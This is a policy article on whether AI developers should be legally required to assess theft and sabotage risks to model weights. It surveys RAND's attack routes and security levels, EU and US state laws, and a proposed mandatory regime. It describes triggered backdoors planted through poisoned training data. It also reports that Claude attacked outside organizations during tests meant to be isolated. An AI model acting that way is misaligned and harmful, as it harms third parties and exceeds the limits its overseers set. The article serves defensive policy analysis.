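# Whether AI developers should be required to assess theft and sabotage risks to model weights

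## What is at risk and what a security assessment does

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants have billions of them, and anyone who has the weights and the code to run them has the model. The weights are stored in very large computer files, which a thief can copy and a saboteur can alter or erase. Governments and researchers disagree about what the law should require of frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability. The narrowest requirement would be to study how someone could steal or damage their weights. Broader requirements would also make them report what they find or bring their defences up to a set standard.

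### Why weights are worth stealing

Training a model costs far more than running a copy of it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the usual cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At that price, the $78 million spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights.

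Developers have other secrets besides weights, including the research know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A stolen weight file works immediately, while a stolen training method can improve many future models but is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

Thieves can also use a stolen model without the developer's restrictions. The developer trains some safeguards into the model, such as refusing to help with a weapon. Others depend on the developer's control of the servers, including filters on questions and answers, logs of use, and the power to close an account. Thieves who run the weights on their own machines avoid this second group entirely. The trained refusals remain in the weights, but thieves can weaken or remove them by training the model further on examples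 in which it complies. Developers use the same technique, called fine-tuning, for ordinary improvements. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary could then redistribute the unrestricted version at scale, and the developer has no way to recall it. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second.

None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has published. RAND left such models out of its study, since there is no point in guarding the developer's copy of weights that anyone can download.

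### Theft and sabotage

Theft of weights means copying them out of the developer's control. The developer keeps its own copy, so it may never notice. Sabotage means deliberately destroying, disrupting or secretly altering the weights, their training or the facilities that hold them. In security engineering terms, theft attacks confidentiality, alteration attacks integrity, and destruction attacks availability.

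Destroyed model files are easier to deal with than secretly altered ones. People notice when the model stops working, and a sound backup restores it, though a wrecked data centre takes much longer to replace. A secretly altered model keeps working. An attacker who can write to the weight file, or slip material into the training data, may be able to plant a behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it. Comparing the file with a recorded digital fingerprint would expose a change made after training, but not poisoned training data, because the fingerprint would match a file that was corrupt from the start. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack that combines sabotage with theft, in which an adversary poisons the training data so that the deployed model leaks its developer's secrets when triggered.

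Defences against one threat can also weaken defences against another. Keeping spare copies of the weights in several places protects against their destruction, but each copy gives thieves another target. RAND lists poorly guarded extra copies as a route to theft and urges developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems. An assessor who looked only at theft might therefore recommend changes that make the developer more vulnerable to sabotage.

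A law that adopted the scale from RAND's 2024 study would have a way to measure protection against theft but not sabotage, because the study covers only theft. It leaves out integrity, availability and the poisoning of training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss integrity and availability only where they affect secrecy. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that protects both the secrecy and the integrity of weights, but only for one specialized kind of facility.

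### RAND's routes, attackers and levels

RAND identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, by interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies and reviewing published evidence of real attacks. It grouped them into nine categories. Four are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI systems, unusual access to data or networks (eavesdropping, for example), physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. Some of the tools are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

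RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and paired each class with the security level needed to stop it.

| Attacker class | People and time | Budget per operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
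| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state-level groups, standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are people with legitimate access who steal or sabotage, or whom others use to do so. They have far less money and skill than a syndicate but are already inside, so they fit this table badly. RAND put them in the same class as syndicates because robust defence against either takes about the same investment.

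The levels are cumulative. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services and sensible passwords, and SL2 is industry best practice applied everywhere. At SL3, the developer reduces the number of people with access, makes staff use the weights through interfaces that resist copying, and keeps two independent layers of defence. SL4 requires four layers, with critical protections built into hardware. SL5 requires eight, and the weights must be stored on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and said that even its more urgent and basic recommendations were not widely used.

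The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method of attack, to work out which measures belong at which level. In RAND's example, an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning stack, the software on which a model is trained and run, while the most capable state has a more than 80 percent chance. For bribery, RAND again put amateurs below 20 percent, and put crime syndicates or insiders at 60 to 80 percent.

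These scores are expert estimates. RAND describes them as a rough "center of mass" of opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The hypothetical target is an average technology company at SL1, which a frontier developer may or may not resemble. Success means completing one step that helps toward the weights, so the 80 percent figure is not the chance that a state steals a model. If a theft takes three independent steps at 80 percent each, it succeeds about half the time. Repeated attempts improve the attacker's odds, and ten independent attempts at only 10 percent each give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. RAND also warned that the nature of attacks on the machine-learning stack could change very rapidly. It thought its scores might well be too low overall, because most of the advanced state operations known to its government interviewees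 had never become public.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale, so the scale is weakest for the attackers that worry governments most. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### How an assessment proceeds

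A security assessment is a structured study of what someone could attack, who might attack it, how they might do it, and how well current defences would work. Methods differ in detail but follow much the same order.

Assessors begin by listing the assets and finding every copy. RAND names five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the company's internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. A forgotten copy on a research server matters as much as the main one, since a thief needs only one copy. If the assessment covers sabotage, the list must also include training data, training runs in progress, backups and the buildings themselves.

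Next they choose which attackers the developer should be able to resist. This depends partly on how dangerous the model's capabilities are and whether an attacker could get comparable ones elsewhere. RAND deliberately leaves that choice to others. The choice also determines most of the cost, because a developer that plans for states rather than criminals may have to change how it builds data centres.

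Once they have chosen which attackers to consider, the assessors trace routes to the weights by combining attack methods. A crime syndicate, for example, might use a convincing email to capture a researcher's password, log in to a server that holds a research copy of the weights, expand the account's permissions and send the file out. It might also bribe the researcher.

Assessors then rate the defences along each route, both on paper and in practice. They check whether a stolen password works alone or the login also needs a physical key, and how fast data can leave the server. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to pass through a connection of one gigabit per second. At one megabit per second it takes about three months, which gives the people watching the network a fair chance of noticing. RAND includes hardware limits on output at SL4, though its experts argued heatedly about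 whether such limits work and how much they would hamper legitimate use. For the practical part, developers commission penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break in. At SL4 the testers also try to get the weights out.

The assessors record a gap wherever the attacker's ability exceeds the defence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues calibrated their security levels in a similar way, comparing experts' ratings of each attack with ratings of the measures against it to produce "gap scores". A company cannot average such scores into a single grade because, as RAND points out, heavy spending against malicious code does nothing about an unlocked door or a bribed employee, and each may give an attacker a separate way in.

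The assessment ends with a repair plan that lists who will close each gap, by when and at what cost. RAND generally advises developers to get one security level's controls working properly before paying for the next. But some measures against the most capable states could take around five years to develop and install, so a developer that expects to need them has to start early. Developers also have to repeat the assessment as their staff, software and copies of the weights change.

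### What a law could require, and who would check

A duty to assess would require a developer to go through these steps and keep the results, but not to fix any problems it finds. A company could therefore lawfully record a serious gap and leave it open.

A duty to report would send some or all of the results to the government or the public. Officials would then know about the gap, as would anyone else who obtained the report. RAND accepts that developers have security information they cannot responsibly share outside the company, so who receives the results and how much detail they get are important parts of the policy.

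A duty to reach a set level of security would force companies to fix weaknesses in their security. Lawmakers could write it as a prescriptive standard, which names the measures to take, or as a performance standard, which names the result and leaves the means to the company. RAND's scale combines the two. It defines each level by the attacker that the system should stop, then lists measures likely to achieve that. An inspector can check whether a company has taken the listed measures, but nobody can directly observe whether a system would stop a state that has not yet attacked it. RAND said that its lists should not serve as requirements or as part of a compliance regime.

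Whichever duty applies, someone has to judge whether the company has met it. The company can sign a statement that it has, which is known as self-attestation. A private auditor can check the company's claims, or a government team can, possibly by trying to break in. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes and treats requirements, verification and enforcement as separate elements, each of which can be strong or weak. Its model of a mandatory regime combines self-assessment with audits, inspections and government penetration tests, while its models for federal contracts and industry certification rely on outside assessors. A legal duty can also rest on self-attestation alone, and a voluntary scheme can require a demanding outside audit.

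Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), although a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law. Supporters of a legal duty want governments to go further. Others would keep assessment voluntary, or make it a condition of selling to the government or of holding an industry certificate. A more sceptical group thinks guarding weights achieves little under any of these arrangements.

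Much of the disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help to answer: how well developers protect their weights today, what happened when security rules for pipelines went from voluntary to mandatory, who should do the checking, and whether methods designed to protect physical facilities can work for a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. The record of audits and self-assessment in the chemical, nuclear, electricity and defence industries bears on the third question.

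## What the law already requires

The European Union and three American states have laws that cover the security of model weights. Each law covers it as one part of broader rules on catastrophic or "systemic" risk, and none separately requires developers to study how someone could steal or sabotage the weights. The EU comes closest, because it requires adequate protection and expects companies to explain how they provide it. The states require large developers to publish their security practices and follow them. The American federal government relies mostly on contracts and voluntary arrangements.

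### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", broadly the most capable models on the European market. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though that threshold is under review.

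*Article 55* requires these providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This is a performance standard, but the article does not define "adequate" or mention weights. However, *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, lists model theft among the dangers to consider and securing weights among the ways to address them.

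Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can sign. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sees a strong incentive to sign, since regulators will assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Article 55 gives the Code slightly less weight. It lets companies rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until official European technical standards exist, but only following those standards gives a company a formal presumption of conformity. A company that follows neither must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

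The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. The Code's drafting chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, and warned that the Act's threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Each signatory must write a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. It has to consider non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers it expects, given what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The Code does not name hostile states, so each company judges whether to expect attacks from them and therefore include them in its goal.

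The Code then lists measures for meeting the goal. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, and restrict entry to data centres. They review who and what has access at least every six months, run background checks on people who could read or change the weights, and isolate models to stop them copying themselves out. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so the Code mixes prescriptive and performance standards much as RAND's scale does.

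Sabotage gets less attention than theft. Signatories must check training data for signs of tampering, which addresses poisoning that a digital fingerprint would miss. But the security measures do not include backups, so a company could follow all of them and still lose its only good copy of a model. The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already free to download.

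Signatories report all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Their report describes the Security Goal, the measures in place and how those measures meet it, including how far they match outside guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may file an interim report by then and send the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report does not have to include the security section, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before any official reads how its developer protects it.

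Signatories must also report serious incidents, and the Code counts the exfiltration (unauthorized copying out) of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

These steps amount to most of a security assessment. The company decides which attackers to defend against, locates the copies of its model weights, tests its defences through "frequent red-teaming" (simulated attacks) and explains whether they are good enough. But the Code calls for regular outside security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a large developer with a good security team can reasonably say its expertise is adequate.

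The Code is stricter about tests of what a model can do. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or they have searched for evaluators and found none. These tests might show that a model can help someone build a weapon, whereas a security review might show that a contractor can copy the model onto a laptop. Capability results affect how strong the defences should be, but a company can pass every capability test while keeping its weights on a badly protected server. Capability testing can also slightly worsen security, and the Code directs companies to consider the risks of giving evaluators deep access to a model.

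The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information about security practices that month. Under the Act, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California

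California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Only large frontier developers, whose annual revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year, must describe how they secure model weights. A young company with a very capable model but revenue below that threshold would not have to do so.

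A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten subjects that the framework must address. The seventh is how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. That clause covers theft and secret alteration, but it does not clearly cover the destruction of weights, an attack on a data centre or the poisoning of training data.

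SB 53 requires large developers to assess whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or that escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition includes risks that arise from a developer's "storage" of a model, so a careful developer might well consider what would happen if someone stole it. But the law does not require the developer to assess how someone could steal the model, or whether its current defences would prevent the theft.

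The law also requires only limited reporting. Developers may redact their published frameworks to protect their cybersecurity, which is sensible because a detailed account of the defences would help an attacker. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit and keep the full version for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state. California's Office of Emergency Services receives regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, but only for risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

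The full act, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for espionage, the developer would probably have nothing to report under this clause, even if it discovered the theft the same day. The clause would require a report only after someone was hurt, when a warning would be less useful to officials.

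Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer can face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant framework, follow its own framework or report an incident, or for making a materially misleading statement about its compliance.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law requires little that these penalties could enforce. The law sets no minimum standard for a company's framework. In ARI's view, a company could publish a framework that says it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant, and a company that regrets a commitment can drop it by publishing a new version. ARI also objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments.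 The Attorney General would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion, so ARI expects enforcement only in fairly egregious cases.

The objection about sufficiency seems right for model weights. The statute requires a developer to describe its practices and follow them, but it sets no standard for judging whether they are good enough. A developer must also publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, which makes it awkward to weaken the practices. That may matter to a company that cares about its reputation or customers, but it would do little to restrain one that never promised much.

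The analysis in the California State Assembly's *SB 53* records that the bill once required independent audits from 2030, and that its sponsors removed this requirement to meet opponents' objections. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The law now relies on self-attestation, backed by a ban on misleading statements and by whistleblower protections. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to use any.

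Two other California bills concern outside assessors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Either bill could make outside assessment easier to obtain or trust, but neither, as introduced, required developers to have their weight security assessed.

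### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendment replaced the original text with one much closer to California's law.

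The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds as California's law and the same clause on unreleased weights, but the surrounding wording is a little stricter. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the listed subjects, while California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" them. This gives New York a better argument against a framework that offers only generalities, though a detailed account of weak security would still meet the requirement.

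New York also gives its regulator a larger role. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and can issue regulations, and the large developers will pay its costs. Those developers must file a disclosure statement at least every two years, which covers ownership, addresses and contacts but not security. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. If the Attorney General brings a case, a developer's first violation can cost it at most $1 million, and the maximum rises to $3 million for each one after that.

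The amendment removed the act's best provision on stolen weights. The earlier bill, also published by the New York State Senate, made the theft of a frontier model's weights a reportable safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The final act adopts California's test of death or bodily injury, so New York will hear about thefts sooner, but about far fewer of them. ARI had also presented the RAISE Act as the better model because the version that the legislature first passed required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections. That comparison no longer holds, since the amended act sets no general standard of reasonable security.

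Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which was signed in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, repeats California's clause on unreleased weights word for word. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the act has the same maximum penalties as New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce it.

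The new requirement is an annual audit by an independent third party, which large frontier developers must commission from 1 January 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit covers compliance with the act's framework requirements. Since the framework has to address weight security, the auditor has reason to ask whether the company does what it has published. For example, if a company's framework limits access to the weights to 50 people, the auditor can ask for the access list.

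The Illinois audit requirement addresses much of ARI's complaint about verification but not its complaint about sufficiency. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as generally tracking the California and New York regimes apart from the audit. Under all three, the developer writes its own framework, so an auditor could confirm that a company kept every promise in a weak one. The audit may also involve little practical testing, and a company whose conduct matches its documents can still do badly when testers try to steal its weights.

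### The federal government

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to include those standards in its contracts. The section covers model weights, and the risks it lists include insiders, tampering and theft. It could lead to the most specific American requirements for weight security, but they would apply to developers only as a condition of defence work.

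As introduced, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a 2025 House bill, directed the National Security Agency to write a "playbook" for defending advanced AI against theft by foreign adversaries. Developers could have used the playbook in their own risk assessments, but the bill did not require them to conduct any.

The executive branch has preferred voluntary arrangements. An order of 2 June 2026 provides for federal review of models whose developers agree to it. Officials who reviewed only the model, however thoroughly, would learn little about the servers, staff and suppliers through which a thief might reach its weights.

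On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could include weight security in its auditor's brief. But the accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, so a company that falls short would face political or commercial consequences.

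### Where a duty to assess exists

The table covers weight security only. Several of these instruments require other assessments, mainly of what a model can do.

| Instrument | Who is covered | Duty to assess weight security | Duty to report or publish | Set level of security | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | In substance, for companies that follow the Code | Yes, to the AI Office | "Adequate" protection | The company, then the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
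| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No | Publish practices; report thefts that cause death or injury | None beyond the company's own framework | Attorney General, with no routine check | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No | Publish practices in detail; report thefts that cause death or injury | None beyond the company's own framework | State office and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
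| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | No, but an annual audit of compliance from 2028 | Publish practices | None beyond the company's own framework | Independent auditor and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Defense authorization act, section 1513 | Defence contractors that supply AI | Depends on contract terms | Depends on contract terms | Depends on contract terms | Defense Department | Contract remedies |
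| Order of 2 June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | No | No | No | Federal reviewers | None |
| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Six companies | No | No | No | External auditor | None |

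## The case for a legal duty

Supporters of a legal duty argue that frontier developers have too little reason to protect their weights well. A developer whose weights are stolen loses sales and some of its lead over rivals, but if the thief uses the model to design a weapon or attack a power grid, other people suffer most of the damage. Competition also rewards developers for moving quickly, and a developer that judges its own security benefits from finding it adequate. Supporters conclude that someone outside the company should set requirements and check that they are met, as American regulators already do at nuclear reactors.

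### Losses that fall on other people

Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a simple model of security spending in 2002 that helps explain why externalities matter here. In the model, each extra dollar a firm spends on security reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before. The firm's expected loss is the size of its loss from a breach multiplied by the probability of a breach. The firm does best if it keeps spending until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

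Suppose that a developer's chance of losing its weights to a thief is 0.1/(z + 1), where z is its security spending in millions of dollars. If it spends nothing, the chance is 10 percent. If a theft would cost the developer L million dollars, its spending and expected loss together come to:

z + 0.1L/(z + 1)

An extra million dollars of spending reduces the expected loss by about 0.1L/(z + 1)² million dollars. The total is lowest when the saving equals the extra spending, which happens when (z + 1)² = 0.1L.

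A developer that stands to lose $1 billion (L = 1,000) therefore spends $9 million and accepts a 1 percent risk. Suppose the theft would also cost other people $9 billion. The best spending for the full $10 billion loss is about $30.6 million, which cuts the risk to about 0.3 percent.

Spending the extra $21.6 million would reduce expected losses by about $68 million in all, but only about $7 million of that saving would go to the developer. The developer would therefore lose money by spending it, even if its managers were competent and understood the risk perfectly.

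These numbers are illustrative, since both the $10 billion loss and the formula for how risk falls with spending are assumptions. The result depends heavily on how the loss is divided between the developer and others. If the developer itself would lose $8 billion of the $10 billion, it would spend about $27.3 million without any law, which is close to the best amount. The argument is therefore strong for a model whose theft would endanger the public, but weak if the theft would mainly help a commercial rival.

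The smooth curve is also a simplification. The first $30 million may do very little against a major state's intelligence service, because the top of RAND's scale requires specialized hardware and isolated networks, which a developer might have to buy all together or not at all. The developer could then reasonably stop at protection against criminals, even if the public would gain from the full set of defences.

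Gordon, Loeb and colleagues later modified their model to include externalities, in a paper collected in the University of Maryland's *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015). Mitch and colleagues cite that paper when they attribute security failures in other industries to firms in competitive markets spending too little on security. They expect the same problem in AI, because the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophic theft.

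Some evidence suggests that developers have underinvested in security. In 2024, RAND judged that developers could adopt all of its priority measures within a year, yet none was in wide use. The model predicts this, but one would also expect it from young companies that had only recently begun to think about spies.

External effects could in principle lead developers to spend too much on security, rather than too little. A thief who would accept any leading model may pick the least protected developer. A developer that improves its defences then protects itself partly by sending the thief to a rival, so developers could outspend one another with little benefit to the public. A common minimum standard would still help, because it would raise the weakest developer's defences.

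A duty to assess would not by itself change spending in this example, because the developer already knows its risk. It would still spend $9 million unless someone else acted on the result, such as a regulator who ordered repairs or a customer who switched to a competitor. In practice, a developer may have underestimated its risk, and an assessment could then persuade it to spend more, but still only as much as its own losses justify.

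### Racing and self-grading

Security measures can slow research. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta notes that stronger protection would require changes that could delay new models, including isolating systems from outside networks and limiting employees' access.

Suppose two developers would each accept a three-month delay to secure their weights if the other did the same. Neither wants to delay alone, because its rival would gain three months. Unless each can rely on the other to delay, both skip the work, even though each would prefer that they both did it. A legal minimum would impose the same delay on both.

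Mitch and colleagues think that frontier AI may be susceptible to this kind of race, and they cite former employees who described a lax approach to safety and security at their companies. However, those employees may not be typical. Several leading developers have published security frameworks, and many have the money and expertise to carry them out. The race may explain weak security, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

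An American law would not slow Chinese developers, so it could end the race between San Francisco companies while worsening their position in the race with China. Supporters of a legal duty reply that a lead is worth little if a foreign intelligence service can copy the model, so the months a company saves by neglecting security may help the thief as much as the company.

The argument about self-grading starts from a conflict of interest. A developer that gives itself a poor grade can lose money, customers and time, while one that grades itself too generously may never be found out, because a theft can go unnoticed.

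Honest staff can miss serious problems too. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic ran 141,006 cybersecurity tests of its Claude model that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. An error left the connection open in a handful of cases, and Claude attacked outside organizations. The break-ins dated back to April 2026, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July, when it audited its tests after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told the reporters that Anthropic found the hacks "because they started looking for them".

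Nobody stole weights in these incidents, and Anthropic's own staff found and disclosed the break-ins. The incidents are good evidence that a company can overlook a serious gap for months if nothing prompts it to check. That supports a duty to assess, but it is much weaker evidence that the assessor must come from outside the company.

Companies' own assessments can also find their security inadequate. According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. Acknowledging these weaknesses did not fix them, and a less candid company could have said nothing. Some people inside the industry also want outside checks. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent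 evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems.

### The SAFE-AI proposal

Mitch and colleagues describe in detail a possible mandatory regime called SAFE-AI (Securing Advanced Frontier Environment—AI). They present it as an illustration rather than a recommendation, alongside models based on federal contracts, industry certification and self-regulation. SAFE-AI would impose all three duties, requiring developers to assess their security, report on it and meet a set standard.

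Congress would first pass a law giving regulatory powers to a new AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. The institute would replace the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models under voluntary agreements. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee major decisions and set the thresholds that determine each developer's duties.

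Developers would register their models and declare how much computation they used in training. The institute would then place them in one of three tiers. Mitch and colleagues offer the thresholds for these tiers as examples.

| Tier | Training operations | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10^26 | Security plan that meets prescriptive and performance standards; regular audits; government penetration tests; continuous reporting |
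| 2 (medium risk) | 10^23 to 10^26 | Security plan that meets prescriptive standards; yearly audit |
| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10^23 | Registration; baseline prescriptive standards; self-attestation |

The law could require developers in the top two tiers to conduct a comprehensive vulnerability assessment covering their systems, infrastructure, staff practices and suppliers. Each developer would use the results to write a site security plan explaining how it would meet the standards, and the institute would decide whether the plan was good enough. A company could then not lawfully record a serious gap and leave it open, which a duty only to assess would allow.

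The prescriptive standards would correspond roughly to SL3 on RAND's scale, and the performance standards to SL3 and SL4. One sample performance standard would require a developer to prevent "sophisticated nation-state actors" from accessing its weights, copying them out or tampering with them. This covers theft and secret alteration but does not mention destruction. It also requires more protection than SL4 provides, so a developer could reach SL4 and still fail the standard as written.

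In 2025, Mitch and colleagues expected the detailed rules to draw on federal technical standards that did not yet exist. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since filled part of that gap. It lists 262 security controls, adapted from an established federal catalogue, and estimates that a developer could put them in place in six to 12 months. Legislators who wanted to require SL3 could now cite this list, although its controls are not designed to stop attacks by major states.

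SAFE-AI would give the government a fairly continuous view of each developer's security. Developers would have to report significant incidents, including unauthorized access and data theft, within 72 hours of discovering them. Unlike the laws in California and New York, SAFE-AI would require these reports even if no stolen model had injured anyone. Developers would also submit the results of regular network scans and quarterly reports on lesser incidents and on how quickly their staff detected and responded to them. The institute would publish an annual summary of common weaknesses without naming companies.

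Inspectors would visit sites, interview staff and check whether each company had followed its security plan. Teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which already test defence contractors for free, would try to break in to some developers' systems. Employees could report violations confidentially, and the law would protect them from retaliation.

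A developer that failed an audit would usually receive a corrective action plan first. It might have 90 days to fix a moderate problem or 30 days to fix a critical one, with monthly meetings to check progress. If it still did not comply, the institute could fine it, publicize the failure, or halt its training or deployment of frontier models.

### Would the penalties work?

The sample fines start at $100,000 for a moderate violation, such as a gap in documentation. Repeated failure to put core security controls in place would cost between $500,000 and $10 million. A critical violation, such as a systemic security failure, would cost at least $10 million, plus perhaps $5 million for each day it continued. To protect smaller companies, Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2 percent.

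For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the cap would be $10 million. The fine for a critical violation would reach the cap at once, so the daily penalty would never apply. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the cap would be $800 million, which the fines would reach after 158 days. A developer with billions in investment but no revenue would have a cap of zero, although its weights might be as dangerous as any other developer's.

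Whether these fines are large enough depends on the cost of compliance. In the worked example, the developer would need to spend an extra $21.6 million, and the fines for a critical violation would exceed that on the third day. The fines would not have to match the $9 billion of harm to other people, because the institute could impose them before any theft. But good protection against states could cost far more than $21.6 million. If it cost $1 billion, the developer with $40 billion in revenue would save money by paying the maximum fine.

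For large developers, the power to suspend operations is therefore more important than the fines. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about $110 million a day, so a one-week halt to all its sales would cost nearly as much as the maximum fine. SAFE-AI's suspensions could be narrower, but even a pause in training would hurt a company that was racing its rivals. The institute might hesitate to shut down a service that many businesses relied on, and developers would probably know that.

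Mitch and colleagues expect SAFE-AI to achieve the highest security of their options, but also to impose the greatest burden, which could slow innovation and make it harder for small companies to compete. They also warn of a "checklist mentality", in which companies do only what inspectors will check, and doubt whether the government has the expertise to keep its rules current. Their ratings are judgments rather than measurements. They interviewed 17 people, relatively few of whom currently work for AI developers, and found too little public data to say which existing regimes produce the best security.

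### A duty to inform the government

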